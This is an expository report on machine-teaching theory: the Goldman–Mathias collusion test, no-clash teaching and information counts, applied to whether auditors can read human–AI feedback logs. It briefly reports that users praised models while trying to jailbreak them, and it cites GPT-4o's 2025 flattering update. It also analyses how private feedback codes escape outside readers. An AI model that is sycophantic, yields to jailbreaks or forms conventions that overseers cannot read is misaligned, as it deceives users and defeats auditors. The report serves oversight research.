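# When feedback between a human teacher and an AI learner becomes a private code

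## Teachers, learners and the records of their feedback

Interactive feedback is information that a person gives a learning system in response to what it has just done, to help it do better next time. In teaching theory, a branch of learning theory, researchers study an idealised form of this exchange to find how few examples a helpful teacher needs to convey a rule. In practice, the teacher and learner often work together for a long time. The teacher finds out which signals work on this learner, the learner adjusts to this teacher's habits, and a signal can take on a meaning that only the two of them know. A convention is a shared way of choosing and reading signals, where another way would have worked as well. It is a private code when the partner can tell from a record of the signals what the lesson was, but an outside reader, who has the record but took no part in the interaction, cannot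 be sure.

In an invented case, a recruiter at a logistics firm uses an AI assistant to sort job applications. In January she explains her corrections in full, writing that applicants who have supervised a warehouse shift go above applicants who have only worked on one. By May she types "too thin" or "like the Leeds batch", and the assistant reorders the applications the way she wants. Often she types nothing and opens the next file. In September an auditor reads the log to check whether the firm treats applicants fairly. The auditor can see that "too thin" worked, because the assistant reordered the applications each time and the recruiter stopped objecting, but several rules fit those reorderings. She might have meant too little supervisory experience, a short CV, or gaps between jobs, and a rule against gaps would count against people who had taken time off to raise children.

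The software in this story is now ordinary. *TellOnce* (2026) describes an add-on that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules, which the agent reuses in later tasks without any change to the underlying model. One of its sample corrections, "clean temporary files before finishing", is easy to understand, but many corrections are less complete. *LiveAsset* (2026) points out that a correction may identify a discrepancy without stating the desired result, as "too thin" does. A user's preferences can also change partway through a log. In the experiments of *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), asking the user before acting gave agents a good start, but when preferences changed, agents that only asked beforehand struggled to drop their outdated beliefs. Agents that also took corrections after acting adapted quickly.

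### What counts as feedback

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback by several criteria, including the person's intent. People evaluate when they rate one output or state a preference between two. They instruct when they demonstrate a task or correct an attempt at it, and they describe when they state a rule. They also give feedback unintentionally, such as by grimacing at a clumsy robot.

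*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as an example of good behaviour that does not depend on anything the learner has done. It defines a correction as a change, Δξ, to a stretch of the learner's behaviour, ξ, such that the changed behaviour, ξ + Δξ, is better than ξ. Someone reading a log of corrections later therefore needs the original behaviour as well as the change to reconstruct the comparison.

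A user's silence can also serve as feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure that only 1–3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so developers look for signals elsewhere. Metz and colleagues note that when people are free to comment or not, a system can interpret the absence of a comment as agreement. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses a similar idea in a training method. A model rereads its past exchanges and classifies the user's next message as positive or negative feedback on its previous action, and a user who simply moves on to the next stage counts as satisfied. That will sometimes be right, but a recruiter who opens the next file may instead have given up and fixed the order by hand.

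Most written feedback in ordinary chats is complaint. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the opening request in 109 stored conversations. More than half of those turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Users rephrased the request, said the answer was wrong (with or without saying how to fix it), or asked for something missing. Praise was rare and not always a good sign. In one of the two datasets, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it.

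Feedback in a log is hard to identify reliably. Two of the researchers, working from the same guidelines, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 on whether a turn contained feedback and 0.60 on which kind it was (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, picked the right category for 49% of turns. Newer models would presumably do better, but the disagreement between the researchers suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the text itself.

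Much of this feedback also applies only to the user who gave it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to classify whether each piece of negative feedback from real chats should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model classified 47.9% as applying to everyone. A human checked 165 of the classifications and marked 86.1% as correct. Their example of feedback that applies to one user is someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Anyone can understand that remark, so it isn't a private code, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that pasta recipes in general should be vegan.

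### Who reads the record afterwards

A feedback record is a log of a teacher's signals, and may also include the learner's behaviour and state at the time. Developers use these records to train the next model, so other learners become outside readers too. Evaluators read agents' logs because the final score doesn't show how an agent reached it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) singles out the agent's written reasoning, which often reveals its intentions before its actions do.

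Investigators read records when something has gone wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists feedback data among the possible causes of an incident, since users may reward answers that agree with them over correct ones. It cites the April 25, 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o overly flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of changes, some of them meant to make better use of user feedback. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. If OpenAI had trouble tracing the cause with everything it had, an outsider with a partial log would have more trouble.

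Auditors should start work before there is an incident. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts should be given deep access to non-public information to verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims, because public information rarely has enough detail. They are writing about the developers of the most capable models. The recruiter's auditor has more modest purposes but also depends on non-public records.

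An experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggests that an auditor who skips the record and checks only whether the assistant's work improved can easily miss what the feedback achieved. The researchers planted errors in model answers and had a second model revise each answer with and without feedback about the error. They then gave a strong judge model the question and the two revisions, but not the feedback. Among cases where only the revision with feedback had removed the error, the judge preferred that revision 80.9% of the time when a small model had done the revising, but only 54.6% of the time when a large one had. The feedback was in plain language, so the experiment did not test private codes.

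European law will soon require some of these records. The EU's AI Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk. *Article 12* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor the system in use. The rules will apply to systems like the recruiter's from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. *Article 26*, published by the European Commission, requires the organisation using the system to keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months.

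Neither article explicitly mentions users' corrections. In the invented case, a firm that kept logs for only the six-month minimum would give its September auditor a log that began in March. The log would include "too thin" but not the January sentences in which the recruiter still said what she wanted.

### The formal picture

The simplified setting of teaching theory helps us ask precisely when a record is readable. It begins with a set of items, such as job applications. A concept is a rule that labels every item yes or no, so it can be written as the set of items labelled yes. The concept class is the set of all concepts the teacher might want to convey. A labelled example is an item together with its correct label under the concept being taught, and a concept is consistent with some labelled examples if it agrees with every one of them.

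Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion*, treat the teacher as a map T from concepts to sets of labelled examples. The labels in T(C), the teaching set for a concept C, must be true of C, and no two concepts may have the same teaching set. The learner is a map L from sets of labelled examples to concepts, and it may answer only with a concept that is consistent with the examples. The pair succeeds if L(T(C)) = C for every concept in the class. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, describe the protocol similarly. The teacher gives the learner one batch of examples, the learner names one concept, and the exchange ends.

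In the early 1990s, Goldman and Kearns and, independently, Shinohara and Miyano gave the classical answer to how large the batch must be. They required the examples to rule out every other concept in the class. The teaching dimension of a single concept is the size of the smallest set of labelled examples that is consistent with that concept and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the largest of these numbers, so it measures the worst case.

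The hardest concept in a class can take many more examples to teach than a typical one. Zilles and colleagues give the example of a class defined over n items. For each item, the class has a concept containing only that item, and it also has the empty concept, which contains nothing. One example labeled "yes" is enough to teach any of the one-item concepts. The empty concept takes all n examples, each labeled "no", because any item the teacher left out might have been a "yes". The teaching dimension of the class is therefore n.

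In other cases a teacher can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner who has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1, where numbers below it get a no and all others a yes. To get within 0.001 of the threshold, a learner who sees random examples needs on the order of 1,000 of them. A learner who can choose which numbers to ask about needs around 10, by halving the interval each time. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to give only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

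### Four concepts on a ring

The running example is a small concept class from Fallat and colleagues. It has four items, numbered 0 to 3, and four concepts. Each concept includes two neighbouring items, with 3 and 0 counting as neighbours. The items could be the four shifts in a warehouse's day, and each concept a vacancy that covers two shifts in a row.

| Concept | Item 0 | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
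|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0,1} | yes | yes | no | no |
| {1,2} | no | yes | yes | no |
| {2,3} | no | no | yes | yes |
| {3,0} | yes | no | no | yes |

Every column has two yeses and two noes, so any single labelled example fits two concepts. For example, "item 0, yes" fits {0,1} and {3,0}, while "item 0, no" fits {1,2} and {2,3}. One example is therefore never enough to identify a concept in the classical model.

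Two labels are enough if the teacher chooses them well. "Item 0, yes" and "item 1, yes" fit only {0,1}, and each of the other three concepts can likewise be taught with a yes for each of its two items. Labels for any two neighbouring items also work, even if one or both are "no". Labels for two opposite items are not enough, because items 0 and 2 always have opposite labels, as do items 1 and 3, so the second label adds no information. The teaching dimension is 2 for each of the four concepts and for the class.

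An outside reader who finds those two examples in a log years later can identify {0,1} just as the learner did, without knowing anything about the teacher or the learner, if the reader knows the four possible concepts and trusts the labels. This holds for every classical teaching set because, by definition, its examples rule out every other possible concept. A teacher and learner can use fewer examples only if the learner relies on something besides consistency, such as an expectation about how this teacher chooses examples, or a coding trick, which is an advance agreement that lets examples stand for concepts regardless of the evidence they provide.

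### Where real feedback departs from the model

The classical model assumes that the concept class, the set of rules the teacher might mean, is known. Neither the assistant nor the auditor has a list of the rules the recruiter might have had in mind. Zilles and colleagues note that a human teacher may not represent a concept the way the machine does. A reader with the wrong list can eliminate all but one of the rules on it and still be left with a rule the teacher never meant.

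It also assumes true labels, and a perfectly helpful teacher may have reason to give false ones. Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner that fits a line y = θx by ridge regression, a method that pulls its estimate of the slope θ towards zero. A teacher who knows this exaggerates to compensate. Suppose the true slope is 2 and the penalty weight, which sets the strength of the pull, is 1. At x = 1 the true value of y is 2, but the teacher shows 4, and the learner computes 4/(1 + 1) = 2. An outside reader who assumes ordinary least squares, which has no pull, concludes from the same data point that the slope is 4, even though the teacher wasn't trying to hide anything.

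Finally, in the model, the teacher gives a single batch of examples, their order doesn't matter, and the teacher never sees how the learner is doing. But the recruiter gave feedback over months, responding to what the assistant had just done. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues that people's feedback tends to depend on how the learner is currently behaving.

These departures affect what an auditor can learn from the exact results. The theorems hold only under the model's assumptions, so applying them to a real log requires inference. The question is when feedback between a teacher and a learner who adapt to each other stops informing anyone outside the pair, and what an overseer or auditor can still recover from the feedback record after that.

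## What teaching theory counts as collusion

In the simplest coding trick, the teacher and learner list the items and the concepts before the lesson and agree that each item stands for the concept in the same position. For the ring of four concepts, they might list the items as 0, 1, 2, 3 and the concepts as {0,1}, {2,3}, {1,2}, {3,0}. To teach {2,3}, the teacher shows item 1 with its true label, "no". That label fits both {2,3} and {3,0}, but the learner doesn't need it, because item 1 is second on its list and so stands for the second concept, {2,3}.

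Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019), in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching*, use this trick as their example of what a model of teaching should forbid. It is harder to say exactly what is wrong with it. The teacher hasn't lied, since every label is true. The learner concludes more than the labels show, but so does anyone who assumes that a teacher chose the examples for a reason. Fallat and colleagues note that there is no general definition of collusion. Theorists have proposed several definitions, which classify some very simple lessons differently.

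### The Goldman–Mathias test

In *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, Goldman and Mathias (1993) wanted a model in which the teacher could adapt to one particular learner but the two could not collude. In the classical model, the teacher has to succeed with every learner who gives consistent answers, even an unimaginative one, which can make lessons much longer than common sense suggests.

Later writers take their definition from the version published in 1996, which has two parts. The teacher's examples T(C) for a concept C must be true of C. A learner L who identifies C from those examples must still identify it when given additional true examples. In symbols, L(S) = C for every set S that contains T(C) and is consistent with C.

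Zilles and colleagues describe a test in which a third party intercepts the lesson and can add any number of true examples, but cannot remove examples or add false ones. The teacher and learner pass if the learner gets the right answer whatever the third party adds.

The coding trick fails because the learner can't tell which example the teacher chose. Suppose the teacher shows "item 1, no" to convey {2,3}, and the third party adds "item 3, yes", which is also true of {2,3}. Item 3 is fourth on the list, so it stands for {3,0}. Both labels are true of {3,0} as well, so the learner can't use them to rule out either set.

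In the recruiter's case, the third party could be a colleague who adds accurate comments to the log. Perhaps one comment on a batch of applications has come to mean "sort by experience", and two comments "sort by length of CV". If the recruiter left one comment and the colleague added another, the assistant would apply the wrong rule and sort by length of CV.

Zilles and colleagues explain the test by saying that the absence of examples cannot encode anything about the concept. This is a little too broad, as shown by their own example of a class containing the empty concept and n one-item concepts. A learner who expects help can identify the empty concept from a single "no", instead of the n required in the classical model, because for any other concept the teacher would have shown the one "yes". The learner's conclusion depends on a missing example, but it still passes the test because nobody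 can truthfully add a "yes" when the concept is empty. The test rules out messages that depend on the teacher leaving out something true.

It also doesn't protect against deletions. A teacher and learner can pass and still leave a log that becomes misleading if someone discards its first two months.

### Why the test comes down to clashes

Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that checking the definition only requires comparing concepts two at a time, even though it covers every true example that anyone might add. Two concepts clash if each is consistent with the other's teaching set, and a teacher is non-clashing if no two concepts clash. They show that a teacher can pass the test with some learner exactly when the teacher is non-clashing.

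To prove this, suppose first that a teacher and learner pass the test even though two concepts, C and D, clash. Every example in the combined teaching sets, T(C) and T(D), is then true of both concepts. The learner must answer C because the combined set contains T(C), but it must also answer D because the set contains T(D). It can't give both answers, so C and D can't clash.

Now suppose the teacher is non-clashing. Then we can construct a learner who passes. Given a set of examples S, this learner answers with a concept that is consistent with S and whose whole teaching set lies inside S. If S consists of T(C) and some further examples true of C, then C qualifies. If another concept D also qualified, T(D) would lie inside S and so be true of C, and T(C) would be true of D, which would be a clash. So C is the only candidate, and the learner answers correctly.

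Fallat and colleagues credit essentially the same proof to Colin de la Higuera, who used it in 1997 in work on learning grammars. In the second half of the proof, the learner has to know which examples the teacher would have used for every concept in the class, so someone who finds only the examples in a log can't follow the learner's procedure.

The no-clash teaching dimension of a class is the smallest number k such that some non-clashing teacher can convey each concept in the class with at most k examples. By the theorem, any teacher and learner who pass the Goldman–Mathias test need at least k examples for some concept in the class.

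For the ring, the number is 1. The teacher conveys {0,1} with "item 0, yes", {1,2} with "item 1, yes", {2,3} with "item 2, yes" and {3,0} with "item 3, yes". "Item 0, yes" also fits {3,0}, but the teacher would have shown "item 3, yes" for {3,0}, and that is false of {0,1}, so the two concepts don't clash. The same is true of every pair of neighbours on the ring, and opposite concepts don't clash because they share no items. To mislead a learner about {0,1}, a third party would have to add "item 3, yes", which isn't allowed because it is false of {0,1}. The classical model needs two examples for each of these concepts.

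The coding trick would have produced the same lessons if the pair had happened to list the concepts in their order around the ring. The test depends only on which examples stand for which concepts, not on whether the pair agreed on the scheme in advance or arrived at it some other way.

A second small class consists of the four subsets of {x1, x2}, which are all the possible yes-or-no rules for two items. Classical teaching again takes two examples, because the learner can't infer one label from the other, but a non-clashing teacher needs only one example.

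| Concept | Example the teacher shows | Other concept that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| neither item | x1, no | {x2} |
| {x1} | x2, no | neither item |
| {x2} | x2, yes | {x1, x2} |
| {x1, x2} | x1, yes | {x1} |

Each example also fits one wrong concept, but no two concepts fit each other's examples. For instance, "x1, no", the example for the empty concept, also fits {x2}, but the example for {x2} rules out the empty concept. Fallat and colleagues' printed version of this scheme mistakenly gives "x2, yes" for both {x2} and {x1, x2}, so the learner couldn't tell them apart. The example for {x1, x2} should be "x1, yes", as in the table and in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' version.

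The scheme extends to all possible rules for m items. The teacher divides the items into pairs and uses the table for each pair, so m/2 examples are enough, rounded up if m is odd. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also prove that no non-clashing teacher can do better. If two rules differ on just one item, at least one of their teaching sets must include that item, or the rules would clash. Each of the 2^m rules differs from m others in this way, so there are m·2^m/2 such pairs, and each pair requires a separate entry in some teaching set. That is an average of at least m/2 examples per rule. Under this test, a helpful teacher can therefore at most halve the length of these lessons.

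For some classes of rules, a teacher and learner can collude in the technical sense just by making the record as short as possible, without meaning to hide anything. A sample compression scheme keeps a few labelled examples from a larger set and recovers the other labels from them. For the class of all rules on five items, one such scheme keeps at most two examples, while a non-clashing teacher needs three. If we treat the compressor as a teacher and the decompressor as a learner, they fail the Goldman–Mathias test. Kirkpatrick and colleagues show that the same is true of every optimal scheme when the number of items is odd and at least five.

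An auditor who knows the teacher's scheme can use the theorem to check it easily, by comparing every pair of concepts. Finding out whether a short scheme exists is much harder. Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that deciding whether one example per concept is enough is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. An auditor who has the list of concepts but not the scheme therefore can't count on working out how much a teacher and learner could have shortened their lessons while still passing the check.

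Theorists also want to compare these lessons with learning from random examples, for which the standard measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of items if its concepts label those items in every possible combination, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The ring has a VC dimension of 2 and a no-clash dimension of 1. Nobody has found a class whose no-clash dimension exceeds its VC dimension, but the general upper bound from Kirkpatrick and colleagues grows with the square of the VC dimension. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, call it an open question whether such a class exists and settle it for one family of classes. Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, say that they have settled it for all finite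 classes, but their proof fails. For a class of VC dimension d, they look for a set of d labels that fits only one concept, make it that concept's teaching set, remove the concept and repeat. They claim in Lemma 2 that such a set always exists, but there is none in a class devised by Manfred Warmuth, which has a VC dimension of 2. Its ten concepts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no on items x1 to x5, are 10001, 11000, 01100, 00110, 00011, 10101, 11010, 01101, 10110 and 01011. The number of concepts that fit each pair of labels is as follows.

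| Labels | On x1 and x2 | On x1 and x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

The class stays the same when every label moves one place to the right and the last label moves to the front, so these two columns cover all ten pairs of items. Every pair of labels fits at least two concepts, so Liu and Li's procedure can't take its first step. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a non-clashing teacher for this class who uses two examples per concept, so the class does not refute the inequality itself. Whether the inequality holds for every class is still an open question.

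### Definitions based on order

The coding trick depends on two arbitrary lists, one of items and one of concepts, and Zilles and colleagues base their own definition of collusion on this. Renumbering the items, shuffling the concepts, or swapping "yes" and "no" for one item throughout the class changes only the problem's labelling. Under their definition, a teacher and learner avoid collusion if such a change relabels their strategies in the same way and alters nothing else. They can't use an agreed order, but they can use general expectations about how a helpful person chooses examples.

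Such expectations can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a rule requires certain bits in a four-bit string to have certain values, and a teacher shows 0100 and 0111 as strings that satisfy it. Most people would guess that the first bit must be 0 and the second must be 1. The examples also fit a rule that restricts only the first bit, but a teacher trying to convey that rule would presumably have varied the second bit. Zilles and colleagues' model of "subset teaching" makes this reasoning precise. In their model, two examples are enough to teach any rule of this kind, however many bits there are, while in the classical model a teacher can need 2^m examples for m bits.

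In subset teaching, the learner starts from the smallest classical teaching sets and looks for the one that contains the example. One class to which this applies has four threshold rules on three items: {x1, x2, x3}, {x2, x3}, {x3} and the empty concept. The smallest classical teaching set for {x2, x3} is "x1, no" and "x2, yes", and for {x3} it is "x2, no" and "x3, yes". Since "x1, no" appears only in the set for {x2, x3}, the teacher can use it alone to teach that concept. Likewise, the teacher can use "x3, yes" alone to teach {x3}.

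This lesson uses no arbitrary order, so it satisfies Zilles and colleagues' definition. But "x1, no" and "x3, yes" are each true of both concepts. If the teacher gives one and a third party adds the other, the learner can't tell whether the teacher meant {x2, x3} or {x3}, so the lesson fails the Goldman–Mathias test.

The one-example lessons on the ring, by contrast, pass the Goldman–Mathias test, but the learner has to know which direction the teacher counts around the ring. This is one reason Fallat and colleagues think the test may be too weak. Neither definition is simply a stricter version of the other.

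Zilles and colleagues also refer readers to work by Dana Angluin and Mārtiņš Kriķis, and to Ott and Stephan (2002), for other treatments of coding tricks. *Learning from Different Teachers* (Angluin and Krikis, 2003) covers teachers who differ from the learner. This matters for collusion because partners who represent concepts differently may have no common list to agree on. The Goldman–Mathias test is still the usual standard in the field.

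### Is the test too strict?

People often change their minds when they get more information, even if it fits what they already believed. Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Telle (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Non-Cheating Machine Teaching*, argue that a good definition of collusion should allow this. In their example, a learner tries to identify a set of numbers, which could be even numbers, odd numbers, powers of three or primes. The learner initially favors simpler sets, so it gives odd numbers a higher prior probability (0.35) than primes (0.2).

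The teacher shows the number 3. The joint probability of the set and the example is 0.022 for odd numbers and 0.013 each for primes and powers of three, so the learner guesses "odd". Then the learner sees 3 and 11. Because 11 is not a power of three, only odd numbers, with a joint probability of 0.004, and primes, with 0.005, remain possible. The learner switches to "prime". But 11 is also odd, so it is consistent with the first guess, and a learner that passes the Goldman–Mathias test could not have switched.

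The switch is sensible because primes are scarcer than odd numbers, so someone picking an example of a prime is more likely to pick 11 than someone picking an example of an odd number. Ferri and colleagues prove that this kind of reasoning is what leads to a change of mind. If, for each concept, all the sets of examples that fit it were equally likely, a new example that fitted two concepts would leave the odds between them unchanged, and the learner would always pass the test.

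A model with probabilities needs its own protection against cheating, though. If a teacher and learner could assign any probability to any set of examples, they could make each set an agreed code word for a concept. Ferri and colleagues show that this freedom would let the pair teach with the smallest possible number of examples. They therefore allow the pair to share only beliefs about single items and concepts, and these must be their real beliefs about the world. The probabilities of larger sets must follow from these by sampling.

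I think this is a good reason not to treat every failure of the test as a private code. -

An outside reader who knows that primes are scarcer than odd numbers can follow the learner's change of mind unaided. This is harder when the beliefs that teacher and learner share are less widely known. For example, a recruiter and her assistant might both expect applicants from one agency to overstate their experience. Their exchanges could be fair by Ferri and colleagues' standard and still puzzle an auditor who has never heard of the agency.

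Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *On Batch Teaching with Sample Complexity Bounded by VCD*, object to the test for a different reason. They imagine a student who has to prove a theorem from premises A, B and C, and finds a proof that uses only A and B. The student may then doubt the proof, because they expect everything the teacher mentions to matter. Premise C therefore does harm even though it is true and consistent with everything else. The Goldman–Mathias test excludes learners who reason like this.

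In place of the test, Mansouri and colleagues propose three conditions:

- Adding concepts to a class should never make the class easier to teach.
- Removing items should never make a class easier to teach, as long as the remaining items still distinguish all the concepts.
- No concept's teaching set should lie inside another concept's teaching set. They call this the antichain property.

They then construct a variant of subset teaching that meets all three conditions and never needs more examples than the VC dimension, a guarantee nobody has yet proved for non-clashing teaching. But the first two conditions concern how the number of examples changes from one class to another, so an auditor studying one pair and one class can't use them to decide whether that pair colluded. Only the antichain property applies directly to the examples in a single scheme.

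That property is a weak restriction. *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching* (Simon and Telle, 2026) compares several alternatives to the Goldman–Mathias test. The most permissive requires only that each concept have a different set of true examples. Another is greedy teaching, in which the pair go through the concepts one at a time and give each the smallest suitable set not already assigned. The class of all possible rules on n items illustrates how much some of these conditions constrain a pair.

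| Condition on the teacher | Examples needed in the worst case, for large n |
|---|---|
| The examples rule out every other concept (classical) | n |
| No two concepts clash (Goldman–Mathias) | n/2, rounded up |
| No teaching set lies inside another (antichain) | between 0.22n and 0.23n |
| Every concept has its own set of true examples | the same as for the antichain property, or one fewer |

So for these classes, a pair who obey the antichain property need at most one more example than a pair who can use any code they like, provided the labels are true. Under Mansouri and colleagues' own model, a pair need far more, because they must use all n examples.

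But in other classes, even that model allows something very close to the original coding trick. Simon and Telle give an example with six items, u, v, a, b, c and d. The four concepts all include a, b, c and d, and differ only in which of u and v they include. The teaching set for each concept starts with all six labels. The teacher then keeps the labels of u and v and one of the other four items, a different one for each concept. That item now appears in only one teaching set, so the teacher can drop u and v. The teacher ends up using "a, yes" for the concept with neither u nor v, "b, yes" for the one with u, "c, yes" for the one with v, and "d, yes" for the one with both.

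Simon and Telle use this example to make a technical point about combining classes, and they don't discuss it as a case of collusion. But the labels in the final scheme carry no information, because a, b, c and d are all labelled "yes" under every concept. The learner gets the whole message from the teacher's choice of item. The scheme fails the Goldman–Mathias test because every pair of concepts clashes. An outside reader who knew all four concepts and trusted every label still couldn't rule out any concept after reading the record.

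## How much of a collusion-free lesson an outsider can read

A lesson can pass the Goldman–Mathias test and still be hard for an outsider to read. For example, the ring of four concepts could represent two-shift vacancies in a warehouse, with items 0 to 3 as the morning, afternoon, evening and night shifts. One recruiter describes a vacancy to her assistant by marking the shift it starts with, so by "item 2, yes" she means evening and night. Another recruiter marks the shift it ends with, so by the same message he means afternoon and evening.

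| Message | Vacancy if the recruiter marks the start | Vacancy if the recruiter marks the end |
|---|---|---|
| item 0, yes | {0,1} | {3,0} |
| item 1, yes | {1,2} | {0,1} |
| item 2, yes | {2,3} | {1,2} |
| item 3, yes | {3,0} | {2,3} |

Both recruiters are non-clashing teachers, so both pass. They use the same four messages, but never the same one for the same concept. A learner therefore needs some exchange to tell the two teachers apart, and Fallat and colleagues, who gave this example, suggest that this exchange could itself count as collusion.

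An auditor who wants to know whether the firm turned away people who couldn't work nights has to tell {1,2} from {2,3}, and "item 2, yes" fits both. If all four vacancies are equally common, a longer log alone doesn't show which convention the recruiter used, because each message turns up equally often under either one. If she never switched conventions, the whole log has only two possible readings, and the auditor could identify the right one by learning the shifts for a single vacancy from another source.

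### Counting the missing bits

The literature on these schemes gives the number of examples, not bits, so the bit counts below are this report's own calculations from the published constructions. They assume that every concept is equally likely.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of N equally likely concepts takes log₂ N bits, which is 2 bits for the ring. The mutual information between the concept C and the message M measures how much a reader learns about one from the other:

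I(C; M) = H(C) − H(C | M)

Here H(C) is the reader's uncertainty about the concept beforehand, in bits, and H(C | M) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading the message. The partner also knows the convention, K, and so learns

I(C; M | K) = H(C | K) − H(C | M, K).

The recruiter follows the same convention whatever the vacancy, so knowing the convention alone reveals nothing about the concept, and H(C | K) is still 2 bits. The message then removes all of the partner's uncertainty, so the partner learns 2 bits. An outside reader who thinks the two conventions equally likely is left with two equally likely vacancies, or 1 bit of uncertainty, and so learns only 1 bit. Finding out the convention would give the reader the other bit.

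How much an outsider learns depends on what they already believe about the convention. An auditor who is 90% sure that this firm's recruiters mark the start has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left after a message, so they learn 1.53 bits. A reader who doesn't know how the recruiter chooses examples and relies only on the labels being true learns 1 bit, because any label on the ring rules out half of the concepts.

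The class of all subsets of two items is equivalent to the ring, because the labels of items 0 and 1 determine the ring's other labels, and its four concepts cover every combination of those two labels. For even m, the scheme that divides m items into pairs therefore works like m/2 separate rings. The partner learns all m bits from m/2 examples, while an outside reader learns m/2 bits from the labels. With ten items, the partner identifies one of 1,024 rules from five examples, but an outsider who relies on the labels still has 32 possible rules.

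That outsider would do much better with a little knowledge of the scheme. Each pair of items has its own small ring, which the teacher can go round in either direction. If the outsider knew how the items were paired and that the teacher went the same way round every ring, only two rules would remain possible, and the outsider would have 9 of the 10 bits. The outsider loses the full m/2 bits when the direction could differ from pair to pair.

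The loss is proportionally larger for parity functions. A parity function picks out certain positions in a string of bits and gives a yes if an odd number of them contain a 1. Four-bit strings have 16 such functions, one for each choice of positions (including none), so a lesson carries 4 bits. Fallat and colleagues show that a non-clashing teacher can convey each function with one example. One way to do this is for the teacher to choose the string according to which of the first three positions the function counts. The string's true label then shows whether the function also counts the fourth.

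| Positions counted among the first three | String the teacher shows |
|---|---|
| none | 0001 |
| 1 | 1101 |
| 2 | 0111 |
| 3 | 1011 |
| 1 and 2 | 1001 |
| 2 and 3 | 0101 |
| 1 and 3 | 0011 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1111 |

For the rule that counts only position 1, the teacher shows "1101, yes". If the rule counted positions 1 and 4, the same string would contain two relevant 1s and the label would be "no". Comparing all 120 pairs of rules confirms that no two clash. For example, "1101, yes" is also true of the rule that counts only position 2. But the message for that rule is "0111, yes", and the rule that counts only position 1 would label 0111 "no".

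The partner learns all 4 bits from "1101, yes", but an outside reader learns only 1, because eight of the 16 rules give that string a yes. Other non-clashing schemes use the same 16 messages. For instance, flipping any of the first three bits in every string the teacher shows produces one, as does adding a fixed parity function to every rule. Across these schemes, "1101, yes" stands for each of the eight rules equally often, so a reader who considers all the schemes equally likely can't learn more than that 1 bit.

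### A stricter test

Fallat and colleagues propose a second, stricter requirement called strong collusion-avoidance. For a finite class, a teacher meets it if no other teacher could use the same set of messages. The other teacher doesn't have to pass the Goldman–Mathias test, but must give true labels and use a different message for each concept. The two recruiters fail the stricter requirement because each could use the other's messages.

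A small change to the warehouse fixes the problem. Suppose it runs five shifts, numbered 0 to 4, and then closes until the next day. No vacancy can run past closing time, so the four possibilities are {0,1}, {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}. The recruiter marks the start, so her messages are a "yes" for item 0, 1, 2 or 3. An auditor who has this list of messages can reason as follows:

- "Item 0, yes" fits only {0,1}, so it must mean {0,1}.
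- "Item 1, yes" fits {0,1} and {1,2}, but {0,1} already has a message, so it must mean {1,2}.
- By the same reasoning, "item 2, yes" must mean {2,3} and "item 3, yes" must mean {3,4}.

The auditor could work out that the recruiter marks the start without being told, because this is the only way to match these messages truthfully to these concepts. That would be true even if the recruiter and her assistant had agreed the scheme in secret.

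The same procedure works for any finite class. The reader looks for a message that fits only one of the remaining concepts, matches it to that concept, crosses both off and repeats. If the reader can match every concept this way, the teacher meets the stricter test and the reader has found the only possible reading. If the reader gets stuck, the matches made so far are still right, but the remaining messages have at least two readings.

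To see why, suppose every remaining message fits at least one remaining concept besides its own. From any of these concepts, we can move to a different one that its message fits, and repeat. There are finitely many concepts, so the path eventually returns to one it has already visited, forming a loop. If we pass each message one step along this loop, every label is still true and every concept still has its own message, so the result is a second teacher with the same set of messages. On the ring, every message fits two concepts, so the reader gets stuck immediately. The loop runs through all four concepts, and passing the messages along it turns the recruiter who marks the start into the one who marks the end.

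### Preference-based and recursive teaching

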